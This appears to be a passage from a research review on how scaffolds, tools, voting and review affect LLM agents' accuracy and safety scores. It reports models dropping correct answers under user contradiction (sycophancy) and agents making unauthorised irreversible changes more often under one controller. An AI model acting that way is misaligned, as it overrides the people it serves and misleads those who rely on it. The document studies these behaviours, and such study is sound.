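Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, although the question contains no information about the review. Contradicting the models changed 15.5% to 34% of answers and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average. The three reasoning models initially had a weaker tendency to answer "truthful" than the other three, but contradiction increased that tendency by about the same amount in both groups.

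Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main text gives an average rise of 12.8 points in "truthful" answers under contradiction, while the results for each model average about 11.2. It also reports that models went from right to wrong on 19.4% of reviews and from wrong to right on 6.1%, which implies a fall in accuracy of about 13 points, not 6.3. Models that were right 60% of the time and changed a random quarter of their answers would lose about 5 points, so a fall of 6.3 could come mostly from indiscriminate switching. A fall of 13 would mean that the models were especially likely to change right answers.

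The fourth condition is the closest to self-critique. As in the reflection control of the debate experiments, the model worked only from its own earlier output, and the user expressed no opinion. Yet every model called more reviews "truthful" than before, by 2.5 to 7.5 points, and every model became less accurate, by 3.5 points on average. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which initially called only 30.5% of the reviews truthful, moved towards "truthful", so the shift didn't simply strengthen each model's first inclination.

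A loss of accuracy here isn't surprising, because judging a review a second time is no easier than the first and the extra turns added no evidence. Jittham suggests that the effect may be larger in full agents, but the scaffolds in this experiment are only extra turns of conversation, without tools or stored files. An agent that could look up the reviewer's booking would have evidence that these models lacked. The models, which include GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, all date from 2025 or earlier.

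### How small errors add up

When every step of a task has to be right, even a low error rate matters. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step is instead decided by a majority vote of three independent calls, a step fails only about 0.03% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 97% of the time.

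Now suppose that one of the 100 steps is hard, and each call gets it right only 40% of the time.

| Votes at each step | All steps at 99% | One step at 40%, the others at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 25% |

Three votes still help in the last column, because they remove the errors at the other 99 steps. Eleven votes do worse than three, because there is little left to gain at the easy steps and a larger vote is more often wrong at the hard one. In the extreme case, a model that is always right at 99 steps and always wrong at one also has an average accuracy of 99%, but it never completes the task.

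A reviewer that corrects 40% of wrong steps and never changes a right one raises the chance of completing the first chain from 37% to 55%. If it also makes one in 200 right steps wrong, the chance falls to 33%, which is lower than with no review. False alarms are a problem for model reviewers. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents, describes models that reject correct steps because they read too much into a rule. On the longest runs, the models' ability to find the first error declined more than their ability to judge individual steps.

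### Steps that inherit earlier mistakes

The calculations above assume that accuracy stays constant along the chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary in which each word has a number. On each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

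A longer prompt might have caused this decline, so the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. With an error-free record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models became. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

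Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested, all from the Qwen3 family. With reasoning on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of likely continuations. Another is that the prompt left out the model's earlier reasoning, so the model worked out each turn afresh.

Earlier errors can still make a reasoning model's final answer wrong. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. A model can therefore get every later turn right and still finish with the wrong sum. Similarly, if an early call in an agent wrongly records that Cedar is never late, every later calculation can be correct and the agent will still order from Cedar. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures in which a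 missing filter or a wrong diagnosis stays in an agent's working files and the agent treats it as correct in later steps.

Studies of agents suggest that such errors are common. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one agent benchmark and 96% on another contained at least one error, and that the agent didn't consistently recover. These figures rely on another model's judgement, and Qwen3-8B is small. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three other benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that it is hard to tell which steps in those tasks were correct.

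Asking the model to check its running total on every turn didn't solve the problem. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but their accuracy fell sharply once the checks filled the available space in the prompt. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, and was possible because the task requires only the latest total. For tasks that need more of the past, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes that the model summarise its work after each stretch and continue from the summary, although a false statement in the summary would still carry over. *The Horizon Gap* describes scaffolds that give each part of a task its own prompt, which keeps an error in one part from affecting unrelated ones.

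Comparing where each choice would lead can also help an agent recover from an early wrong step. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that did this recovered consistently, while agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered. The environments were predictable and fully structured, which makes looking ahead much easier than in most real work.

### A million steps without an error

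Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined short prompts with voting at every step to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

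The scaffold made separate calls for each move and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and has no reasoning training. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, the system would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly.

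Several features of the task made this possible:

- The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The positions of the disks and the previous move contain all the other information needed for the next move. Each call could therefore start afresh, without a record of earlier mistakes.
- Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches.
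- No wrong answer was more likely than the right one at any step, and errors rarely coincided. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, there was no step that the model got wrong both times.

The scaffold also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted instead of repairing them. The researchers had found that such replies were more often wrong and made several calls more likely to fail at the same step. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of sampling. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

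Voting isn't always this effective. Sinha and colleagues tried it on each turn of their adding task with Gemma 3 12B and found only a marginal improvement. The calls all had the same history in their input, which may have led to the same mistakes, but the model might also have been consistently wrong at some steps.

The Towers of Hanoi system completed a task far beyond any single call to its model, which supports the system view. But the model was already right at almost every step, people supplied the plan, and voting removed only noise, which supports the model view. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary short program can also solve the puzzle, so the result matters mainly for tasks that people can't program directly but can still divide into small, checkable steps. They say the central question for their method is which important tasks can be divided this way. In preliminary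 work, the model also did the dividing, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

### What would settle the point

Researchers could collect long runs by current reasoning models and mark where the models' own errors first appear. They could then restart each run just after the error and compare four kinds of review: by the same model, by the same model with the draft labelled as someone else's, by a different model, and by the same model with new evidence. Each kind of review should use the same number of calls. The test should also include runs without errors, to count how often each kind of review replaces a correct step with a wrong one.

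If the same model, given no new evidence, regularly caught its own errors and rarely made correct steps wrong, that would support the system view, because the corrections would come from how the calls were arranged. If correction required a different model or new evidence, the model's errors would persist in the way the model view expects. The case for assessing only configurations would be strongest if the best kind of review varied by model or task.

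## What tools correct and what they leave to the model

A calculator reliably does arithmetic that a language model does unreliably, so tools seem to offer the strongest reason to judge the system as a whole. If the system is the reasoner, a good tool removes an error from the reasoner. If the model is the reasoner, the tool corrects only the step it performs, and the model can still give it the wrong problem or misuse the result. If only configurations of model and tools can be assessed, the benefit depends on how well this model uses this tool.

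Later tool-using systems followed two early methods. In program-aided reasoning, introduced in 2022, the model writes its solution as a program and an interpreter runs it. Toolformer, built at Meta in 2023, learned when to call a tool by keeping the trial calls whose results helped it predict the following text.

### Five steps, one of them reliable

Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease that 1% of similar people have. This 1% is the base rate. The test detects 90% of cases (its sensitivity) but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people (its false-positive rate). With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the probability that the patient has the disease is:

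b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Of 1,000 such people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy people. So the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is 9 in 98, or about 9%. An agent that uses code to get this answer has to complete five steps.

| Step | How it can fail here |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a tool is needed | The model answers "90%" at once, confusing the sensitivity with the answer |
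| Choosing the tool | It searches for the test's accuracy and reports that figure |
| Stating the problem | It passes the code a base rate of 10% |
| Computing | It makes an arithmetic mistake, which running code prevents |
| Using the result | The code returns 9%, and the model dismisses this as too low |

The code makes only the fourth step reliable. If the model passes in a base rate of 10%, perhaps because it found a figure for patients whom a specialist had already referred, the same correct code returns about 53%. A doctor who would operate at any probability above 30% would then decide to operate when they shouldn't. Rerunning the code can't reveal the mistake, because it returns the same result.

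Even a perfect calculator can lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model working alone sets up 90% of problems correctly and calculates 80% of those correctly, so it is right 72% of the time. With the calculator, it would be right 90% of the time if it still set up problems equally well. But if the calculator's input format causes more errors and the model sets up only 70% of problems correctly, its accuracy falls to 70%.

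Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found a drop of this kind with Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. It solved 63.4% of a set of mathematics problems without tools, 48.6% when prompted to use a code interpreter, and 77.0% after training with the interpreter. They didn't trace the drop to a particular step, but the interpreter ran code correctly throughout, so the problem must be how the model used it.

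### Models that overrule a solver

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, tested the third and fifth steps on 180 joint decisions. In two of the three task sets, a pair of agents planned a menu, and each agent could see only some of the ingredients and the guests' preferences. In the third, a leader and two workers divided ten jobs among themselves, and each could see only its own resources and part of the shared ones. The agents in each group ran on the same model and had up to six rounds of conversation to agree on a plan.

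In the version with tools, the model first estimated the full situation from what it had seen and heard. A solver then calculated the best plan for that estimate, and the scaffold put the plan in the model's prompt. The model therefore did not have to recognize that it needed a tool or choose one. A final plan scored 100 if it was the best possible and 0 if it broke a constraint, such as by using more ingredients than were available.

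Tools raised the average score in 13 of 21 comparisons (seven models on three sets of tasks). On job allocation, they raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 53 to 81 and Qwen3-32B's from 6 to 47. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower with tools on all three sets, but each set has only 60 tasks, so differences this small could be due to chance.

To find out why some models gained so little, Wang and colleagues compared the solver's last plan with the agents' final decision.

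| | Score of solver's plan | Score of final decision | Solver's plan adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, menus | 94.2 | 93.1 | 86% |
| GLM-4.7, menus | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, menus | 42.3 | 25.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.1, job allocation | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, job allocation | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, job allocation | 58.6 | 52.5 | 22% |

The solver always finds the best plan for the estimates it receives, so when its plan scores below 100, the loss comes from stating the problem with wrong estimates. Any further loss comes from what the agents did with the plan. On job allocation, GPT-5.1 lost about 3 points in stating the problem and 21 in using the plan, while Qwen3-Next lost 41 and 6.

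GPT-5.1 never adopted the solver's plan on these tasks. It tended to do the calculation itself and propose a different plan. The adoption rate counts only exact matches, so an equally good alternative would count as a rejection. But the drop from 96.7 to 76.1 shows that its alternatives were worse on average.

Wrong estimates hurt weaker models most. With tools, Qwen3-32B scored 19 on menus with numerical preferences when two agents had to pool what they knew, and 91 when a single agent received all the information already combined. The single agent also didn't have to reach an agreement, which may explain some of the difference.

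In one failed run, three agents could see 63, 74 and 204 units, respectively, of a shared stock of ingredients. Their instructions were to add these figures, and the solver's plan was feasible with the total of 341. But two agents compared the plan with their own small shares and distrusted it. The leader, who could see 204 units, went along with their doubts, and the group ended with an invalid allocation. Without the solver, the agents agreed on a small, safe plan that was valid.

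Wang and colleagues turned off the models' internal reasoning and used only one scaffold, so GPT-5.1 might accept more of the solver's plans in another configuration.

### Whether to endorse a tool's output automatically

GPT-5.1 adopted the solver's plan 86% of the time for menus and never for job allocation. By Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, the solver comes close to being part of the reasoner for menus but does not meet the condition for job allocation.

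Automatic endorsement isn't always desirable. An agent that automatically trusts its code will report a 53% chance of disease when the right figure is 9%. Yet in all six rows of the table, the agents would have scored higher by accepting the solver's last plan, even when it was based on poor estimates. This is probably because a model's own plan starts from the same estimates, so replacing the solver's plan keeps their errors and adds the risk of a calculation error.

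A surprising output is a good reason to check the inputs again. In the failed run, the two agents who doubted the plan were right to be puzzled, because it used more than either of them could see. Adding up all three shares would have resolved their doubts.

A scaffold can encourage this kind of check. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov tested coding agents on 25 games whose rules they had to work out by playing. One version kept notes on the rules in ordinary text. Another also had to write the rules as a program that simulates the game. Such a program is useful for planning only if the agent has understood the rules. The most elaborate version also had to simplify its program and check that the program reproduced every observation recorded so far.

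With GPT-5.5, the agents that only had to keep notes did better than those that also had to write a simulator. The version that checked its simulator against the record came first with both models and at both levels of reasoning effort, sometimes narrowly, but it used far more resources. It also received templates and checking programs that the others lacked, so the check may not fully explain its lead. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, completed every level with text notes alone. But these games were public before that model's release, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

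### Rules for when to test and when to stop

A scaffold can also decide whether to use a tool. The proposal for a Bayesian controller described earlier included no experiment, but *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) has since reported one. The controller starts with a probability that the draft is correct, set to the share of first drafts that were correct on past tasks. It can run a syntax check, run the public tests or request a review by Claude Haiku 4.5, and it updates the probability by Bayes' rule after each. It can also request another draft, run the full tests or give up. A program that passes the full tests scores 100, minus a deduction for every action.

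One version of the controller looks a single step ahead. The other plans three steps ahead and takes into account how often a revision fixes faulty code or breaks correct code. The researchers compared both with eight fixed policies, using six models and nine benchmarks:

- running the full tests on every draft;
- running them on three drafts and keeping the best;
- running them only if one cheap check passes (three policies, one for each check);
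- running them only if every cheap check passes;
- Self-Refine, and a similar method called Reflexion that keeps a record of past failures.

The controllers did best on SWE-Bench, two sets of real software repairs, where running the full tests subtracts 90 units from the score. They beat the policy of testing every draft by 43 to 75 units per task, but much of this gain probably came from giving up. Claude Haiku 4.5's first draft was correct on about 21% of the smaller set, so testing every draft scores about 21 − 90 = −69 per task. An agent that gives up at once scores 0, which is 69 better, close to the controllers' reported gain of 67. Giving up at once wasn't among the eight policies compared, so the comparison doesn't show how much the controllers gained by weighing evidence.

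Giving up can still be rational. At these costs, the full tests are worth running only when a draft has more than a 90% chance of being correct. Applying this threshold lets a controller save money, but it doesn't repair any software.

On the other seven benchmarks, the version that plans ahead usually came within 5 units of testing every draft, with one gain of about 11. The one-step version sometimes lost more than 15 units. Over a wide range of costs for the full tests, testing every draft was best at the low end. At moderate costs, testing only the drafts that passed the public tests often did as well as the controllers or slightly better.

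The reviewer's usefulness depended on which model had written the code. On the smaller SWE-Bench set, it approved correct drafts by GPT-5 mini about 50 percentage points more often than faulty ones. For drafts by Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model as the reviewer, the difference was less than 1 point. On the larger set, the difference for Haiku's drafts was about 38 points, so difficulty judging its own work can't fully explain the reviewer's poor result on the smaller set. A controller that had learned the reviewer's reliability from one model's code could badly misjudge its reliability on another's, as one would expect on the third view.

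In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called SURE-Act to choose between asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. The log of a past run shows only what followed the action the agent took, so the researchers saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted kind of action from each. A small model learned from the 3,115 outcomes to predict an action's chance of success, its cost and the risk of an unauthorised irreversible change. SURE-Act picks the action with the highest predicted success after subtracting the predicted cost and risk, and the agent's own model, which stays unchanged, carries it out. If SURE-Act picks the same kind of action three times in a row, it returns control to the agent for the rest of the task.

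On new kinds of task, the SURE-Act controller raised the average score (out of 1) by 0.058 with Qwen3-4B, 0.022 with Qwen3-8B and 0.025 with Qwen3-14B, compared with the same agents without it. The gains with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B could be due to chance after accounting for differences between kinds of task. With the controller, agents made unauthorised irreversible changes more often in every evaluation for which the researchers reported them.

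SURE-Act scored 0.15 and 0.14 higher than decision rules adapted from two other systems, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act. This is a weak comparison, because both rules overrode the agent at every decision and almost always did worse than leaving it alone. Without its stopping rule, SURE-Act overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered the score by 0.071, whereas with the rule it intervened at 23% and raised the score by 0.034. Liu and colleagues couldn't show that SURE-Act's choices were better than a fixed schedule of actions that interrupted the agent about as often, so the benefit may come partly from interrupting rarely.

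### Search and overconfidence

A search engine can work correctly and still return something false, or something true about the wrong population, such as the 10% base rate. The model uses these results to set up the problem, so errors in them enter before any calculation.

Xuan and colleagues compared how search and code affect confidence. They took the questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong in all three set-ups (without tools, when instructed to use tools, and after training to use them) and averaged its stated confidence in those wrong answers.

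| Stated confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool by instruction | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, single-fact questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, questions that combine facts | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, school and competition mathematics | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search also made the model more accurate, raising its score on the single-fact questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, but the model became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. Xuan and colleagues suggest that retrieved text is noisy and encourages false certainty, while an error message from code is hard to misread. However, they used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject matter could explain part of the difference between the tools.

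Larger models have the same problem when they use search. *Look It Up*, a 2025 study, reports that web search made models more accurate but less well calibrated. One measure of error in GPT-5's stated confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the other rose from 0.15 to 0.29.

*TimeSeek* (2026) tested forecasting agents and found that search helped with questions about economics and sport, but often made no difference or made forecasts worse in politics and technology. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which search improved calibration on general questions.

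An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still be useful for ranking its answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), web agents were right at most 53% of the time when they claimed to be 90% to 94% sure, and almost never right when they were less than 70% sure. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that had to decide whether to act or ask a question. A scaffold could correct for the overconfidence by treating a claim of 92% as a probability of about one half, if it had enough past results from the same configuration. Training can also reduce the problem in the model itself. When Xuan and colleagues rewarded search agents for accurate confidence as well as right answers, the agents' calibration error fell by up to 68%.

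### Searching for what one already believes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that most studies of language models look for this bias in how a model judges the evidence it is given, but an agent with a search tool also chooses which evidence to search for.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the two separately. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so the models couldn't answer from memory. An agent could take up to eight actions, searching a collection or opening documents, before answering a question. In some runs, the user first suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how much the suggestion lowered accuracy and how much less often the agent's searches found a document that contradicted it.

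| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in runs that found contrary evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none detected | none detected |

The two GPT models often ran searches that missed the contrary evidence. MiniMax, GLM and Haiku found it as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so they failed after the search, by not opening the document or not acting on its contents. Giving some weight to a user's suggestion is reasonable, but these agents had a tool for checking it.

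Telling agents to look at contrary evidence wasn't a reliable fix. In exploratory tests, some instructions made agents open more contrary evidence while their accuracy fell, and others improved accuracy with little change in what the agents opened.

The order of search results mattered too. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points, when the first document supported the wrong answer instead of the right one. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had a detectable effect on only one of them. This comparison probably overstates the harm done by searching, because the searching agents had only three actions and couldn't open all five relevant documents.

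Some models relied on the misleading document even after opening the accurate one. When the misleading document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69% of the runs in which it had opened the accurate document. Claude Opus 5 gave no wrong answers in the 58 runs in which it had opened that document, but it didn't open it in most runs, and all its mistakes came in those runs.

Agents can trust tools too much or too little. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents often accept tool outputs without question, whereas GPT-5.1 rejected a solver that was nearly always right. A general instruction to trust tools more, or less, would help one kind of agent and harm the other.

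### When correct use counts in the agent's favour

Suppose two agents report a 9% chance of disease. In the first, the scaffold takes the base rate from a hospital database, runs the code and passes the answer to the model to print. In the second, the model finds two published base rates, chooses the one that fits the patient, writes the code and checks that the result makes sense. Both answers are good, but only the second is evidence that the model reasons well.

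The difference would show if the case changed. If the patient had a family history that raised the base rate to 10%, the second agent should report 53%, which would now be correct. It should look for a mistake if the code returned a probability of 530%, and it shouldn't run any code if the doctor only asked what "sensitivity" means. Correct use of a tool counts in favour of an agent's own rationality to the extent that the agent would have used the tool differently, or not at all, if the reasons had been different, and a single right answer is weak evidence of that.

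By that standard, a scaffold can make a system more rational by leaving less to the model. If the scaffold in Wang and colleagues' experiment had submitted the solver's last plan automatically, GPT-5.1's score on job allocation would have been about 97 instead of 76. Defenders of the system view can count this as better reasoning, while defenders of the model view would say that the improvement came from removing the model's judgement from the last step.

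### What would settle the point

Researchers could test several current models on the same problems in several scaffolds, correcting one step of tool use at a time. In one version they would tell the model when it needs a tool and which one, in another they would supply the correct inputs, and in a third they would use the tool's output as the final answer. The improvement from each correction would show how much performance the model loses at that step. Some runs should also include a faulty tool or a misleading document, to test whether the agent notices.

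If exact tools removed most errors without any of these repairs, that would favour the system view. If each model kept making the same mistakes in stating problems and using results with every scaffold, that would favour the model view. If the weakest step changed from one combination of model and scaffold to another, as it did between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Next, success with a tool in one configuration would poorly predict success in another.

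## How much the same model changes from one scaffold to another

Running one model in several scaffolds is the most direct way to compare the three views. If the system is the reasoner, behaviour should change a lot, because part of the reasoner has changed. If the model is the reasoner, its characteristic errors should persist and better models should still outperform weaker ones. If only configurations can be assessed, a scaffold's effect should depend heavily on the model inside it.

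### Safety scores in four configurations

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models, as they were in February 2026, in four configurations:

- a single call;
- a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt;
- a critic, in which a second call checked the first answer for bias, sycophancy and factual errors, and the model could then revise it once;
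- map-reduce, in which one call split the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answered them, and a last call used their answers to reach a final one.

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share counted as safe was 75.9% for single calls, 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop under map-reduce varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro gained about one point each.

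The small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about agents that act. The loop called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with records. The rest were single calls with a longer prompt.

The critic had a small effect on average, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage gave the answer. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the passage didn't. The critic apparently made models more reluctant to name anyone, even when the evidence was clear.

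Gringras also compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy on bias questions stayed within 4 points of its single-call score. An aggressive instruction to look for bias lowered every model's accuracy, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2. A similar instruction about misconceptions raised every model's score on the misconceptions test, by up to 18.7 points. The wording of the prompts therefore mattered more here than the number of calls.

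### Workers that never see the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from what it sent to workers. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the call that split the question, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The last call received the original question with its options, along with the workers' answers to different questions.

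Suppose a question has four options for what happens to someone who swallows chewing gum. A worker asked only what people believe about swallowing gum may correctly report the myth that it stays in the stomach for years, and the last call may then choose that option as the answer.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers and told them to take the options into account. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions about bias and misconceptions.

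| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. The added instruction may explain some of the improvement. Using several calls didn't by itself lower scores. In another experiment, three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this arrangement and a single call each gave 772 good answers out of 1,100.

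Missing options don't explain the sycophancy results as well. In these questions, a user describes their background and views and then asks for the model's opinion. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | Single call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
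| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

When Gringras gave Opus a smaller set of such questions in both formats, Opus resisted the user's view 75% of the time without answer options and 42% of the time with them. The two formats had different scoring methods, but the result suggests that losing the options should, if anything, have helped Opus.

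Gringras therefore checked whether the sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions, which they did in 50% of Opus's runs and 26% of Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view in 19% of the runs with such a mention and 46% of those without, compared with 12% and 36% for Llama. Llama may have improved because most of its workers were never shown the user's views. This is only a correlation, because each model wrote its own sub-questions and may have mentioned the user's views mainly where it would have agreed with them anyway.

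### Whether the reasoner changed

A defender of the model view can say that the workers answered the questions they received, which weren't the questions on the test. This defence fits Opus's results on bias and misconceptions, because restoring the answer options removed nearly all of its drop in score.

But in map-reduce, the same model both writes the sub-questions and answers them. The scaffold required sub-questions, and the model wrote ones that left out the options. The model also made the final choice with the full question in front of it, and could have ignored unhelpful notes at that point.

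The case is simpler on the system view. The system gave a worse answer to the same question, so it reasoned worse. That verdict helps someone decide whether to deploy the system, but it doesn't show what to repair.

A reasonable test is to restore the missing information and see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the loss is weak evidence about how the model would judge the full question. By this test, map-reduce hardly changed Opus's judgement on bias and misconceptions, but Llama's loss on those questions needs another explanation. Nobody has run the equivalent test for sycophancy, which would remove the user's views from the workers' prompts.

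### How a small average can hide large effects

The five changes in sycophancy under map-reduce average about +0.4 points, although the models moved up or down by about 9 points on average. Someone who saw only the +0.4 would badly underestimate the harm to Opus. By contrast, asking a model to list reasons for and against its answer moved all six of Jittham's models in the same direction.

A scaffold can change many individual answers while barely changing the overall score. On a control test of factual knowledge about AI, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of answers switched between right and wrong. Some of those answers might also have switched on a second run of the same configuration.

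Gringras also estimated how much of the variation in all the answers each factor explains. The benchmark explains 15.1% and the scaffold 0.5%. The interaction between model and benchmark explains 1.9%, and that between scaffold and benchmark 1.5%. For the five models with results on all four benchmarks, the published averages imply roughly 1% for the model and 0.4% for the interaction between model and scaffold.

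These shares are small partly because each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation is between questions. Opus gave unsafe answers about 30% of the time in map-reduce and 15% in single calls. Although the first rate is double the second, the choice between these two configurations explains only about 3% of the variation in whether Opus's answers were safe.

The shares change a lot if each model's answers are first averaged within each configuration. Across the 20 averages for the five models, the model accounts for about 53% of the variation, the scaffold for 29% and their interaction for 18%. Nearly all of the scaffold's share comes from map-reduce. The 0.5% and 29% figures therefore describe the same effect, but the larger one is more relevant to someone choosing a configuration.

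The 15.1% for benchmarks mostly reflects how different the tests are. Single calls gave safe answers to 91% of the bias questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions. This gap is a good reason not to combine the benchmarks into one safety score, but the choice of scaffold can still matter.

### Scaffolds and task success

Scaffolds seem to matter more for whether agents complete tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that records accuracy and cost. Its tasks include programming, web browsing and scientific work, and most benchmarks used both a general scaffold and one built for that benchmark.

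The benchmark and the amount spent together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On one scientific benchmark, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others.

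The comparison is somewhat biased against models. Better models tend to cost more, so accounting for price before comparing removes some of their advantage. Also, most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the analysis can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while each model gets a single effect across all benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Their results are stronger evidence that scaffolds have a large effect than that scaffolds matter more than models.

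On one benchmark, Claude models did exceptionally well in the Claude Code scaffold. Anthropic makes both the models and the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that companies may gain an advantage by developing a model and its scaffold together, but they can't tell from their data whether this explains the result.

### Why bias and task success may respond differently

A question that tests for bias or sycophancy usually contains everything the model needs to answer it. A scaffold can distort the question or tell the model to be careful, but adding a tool such as a calculator won't help. Many agent tasks, however, are impossible without something the scaffold provides, such as access to files or a record of earlier moves. A model that can't do a task in one scaffold can therefore do it easily in another.

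Long tasks also magnify small improvements, because slightly higher accuracy at each step can make an agent much more likely to complete the whole task. These gains can't add up when a model answers a single multiple-choice question.

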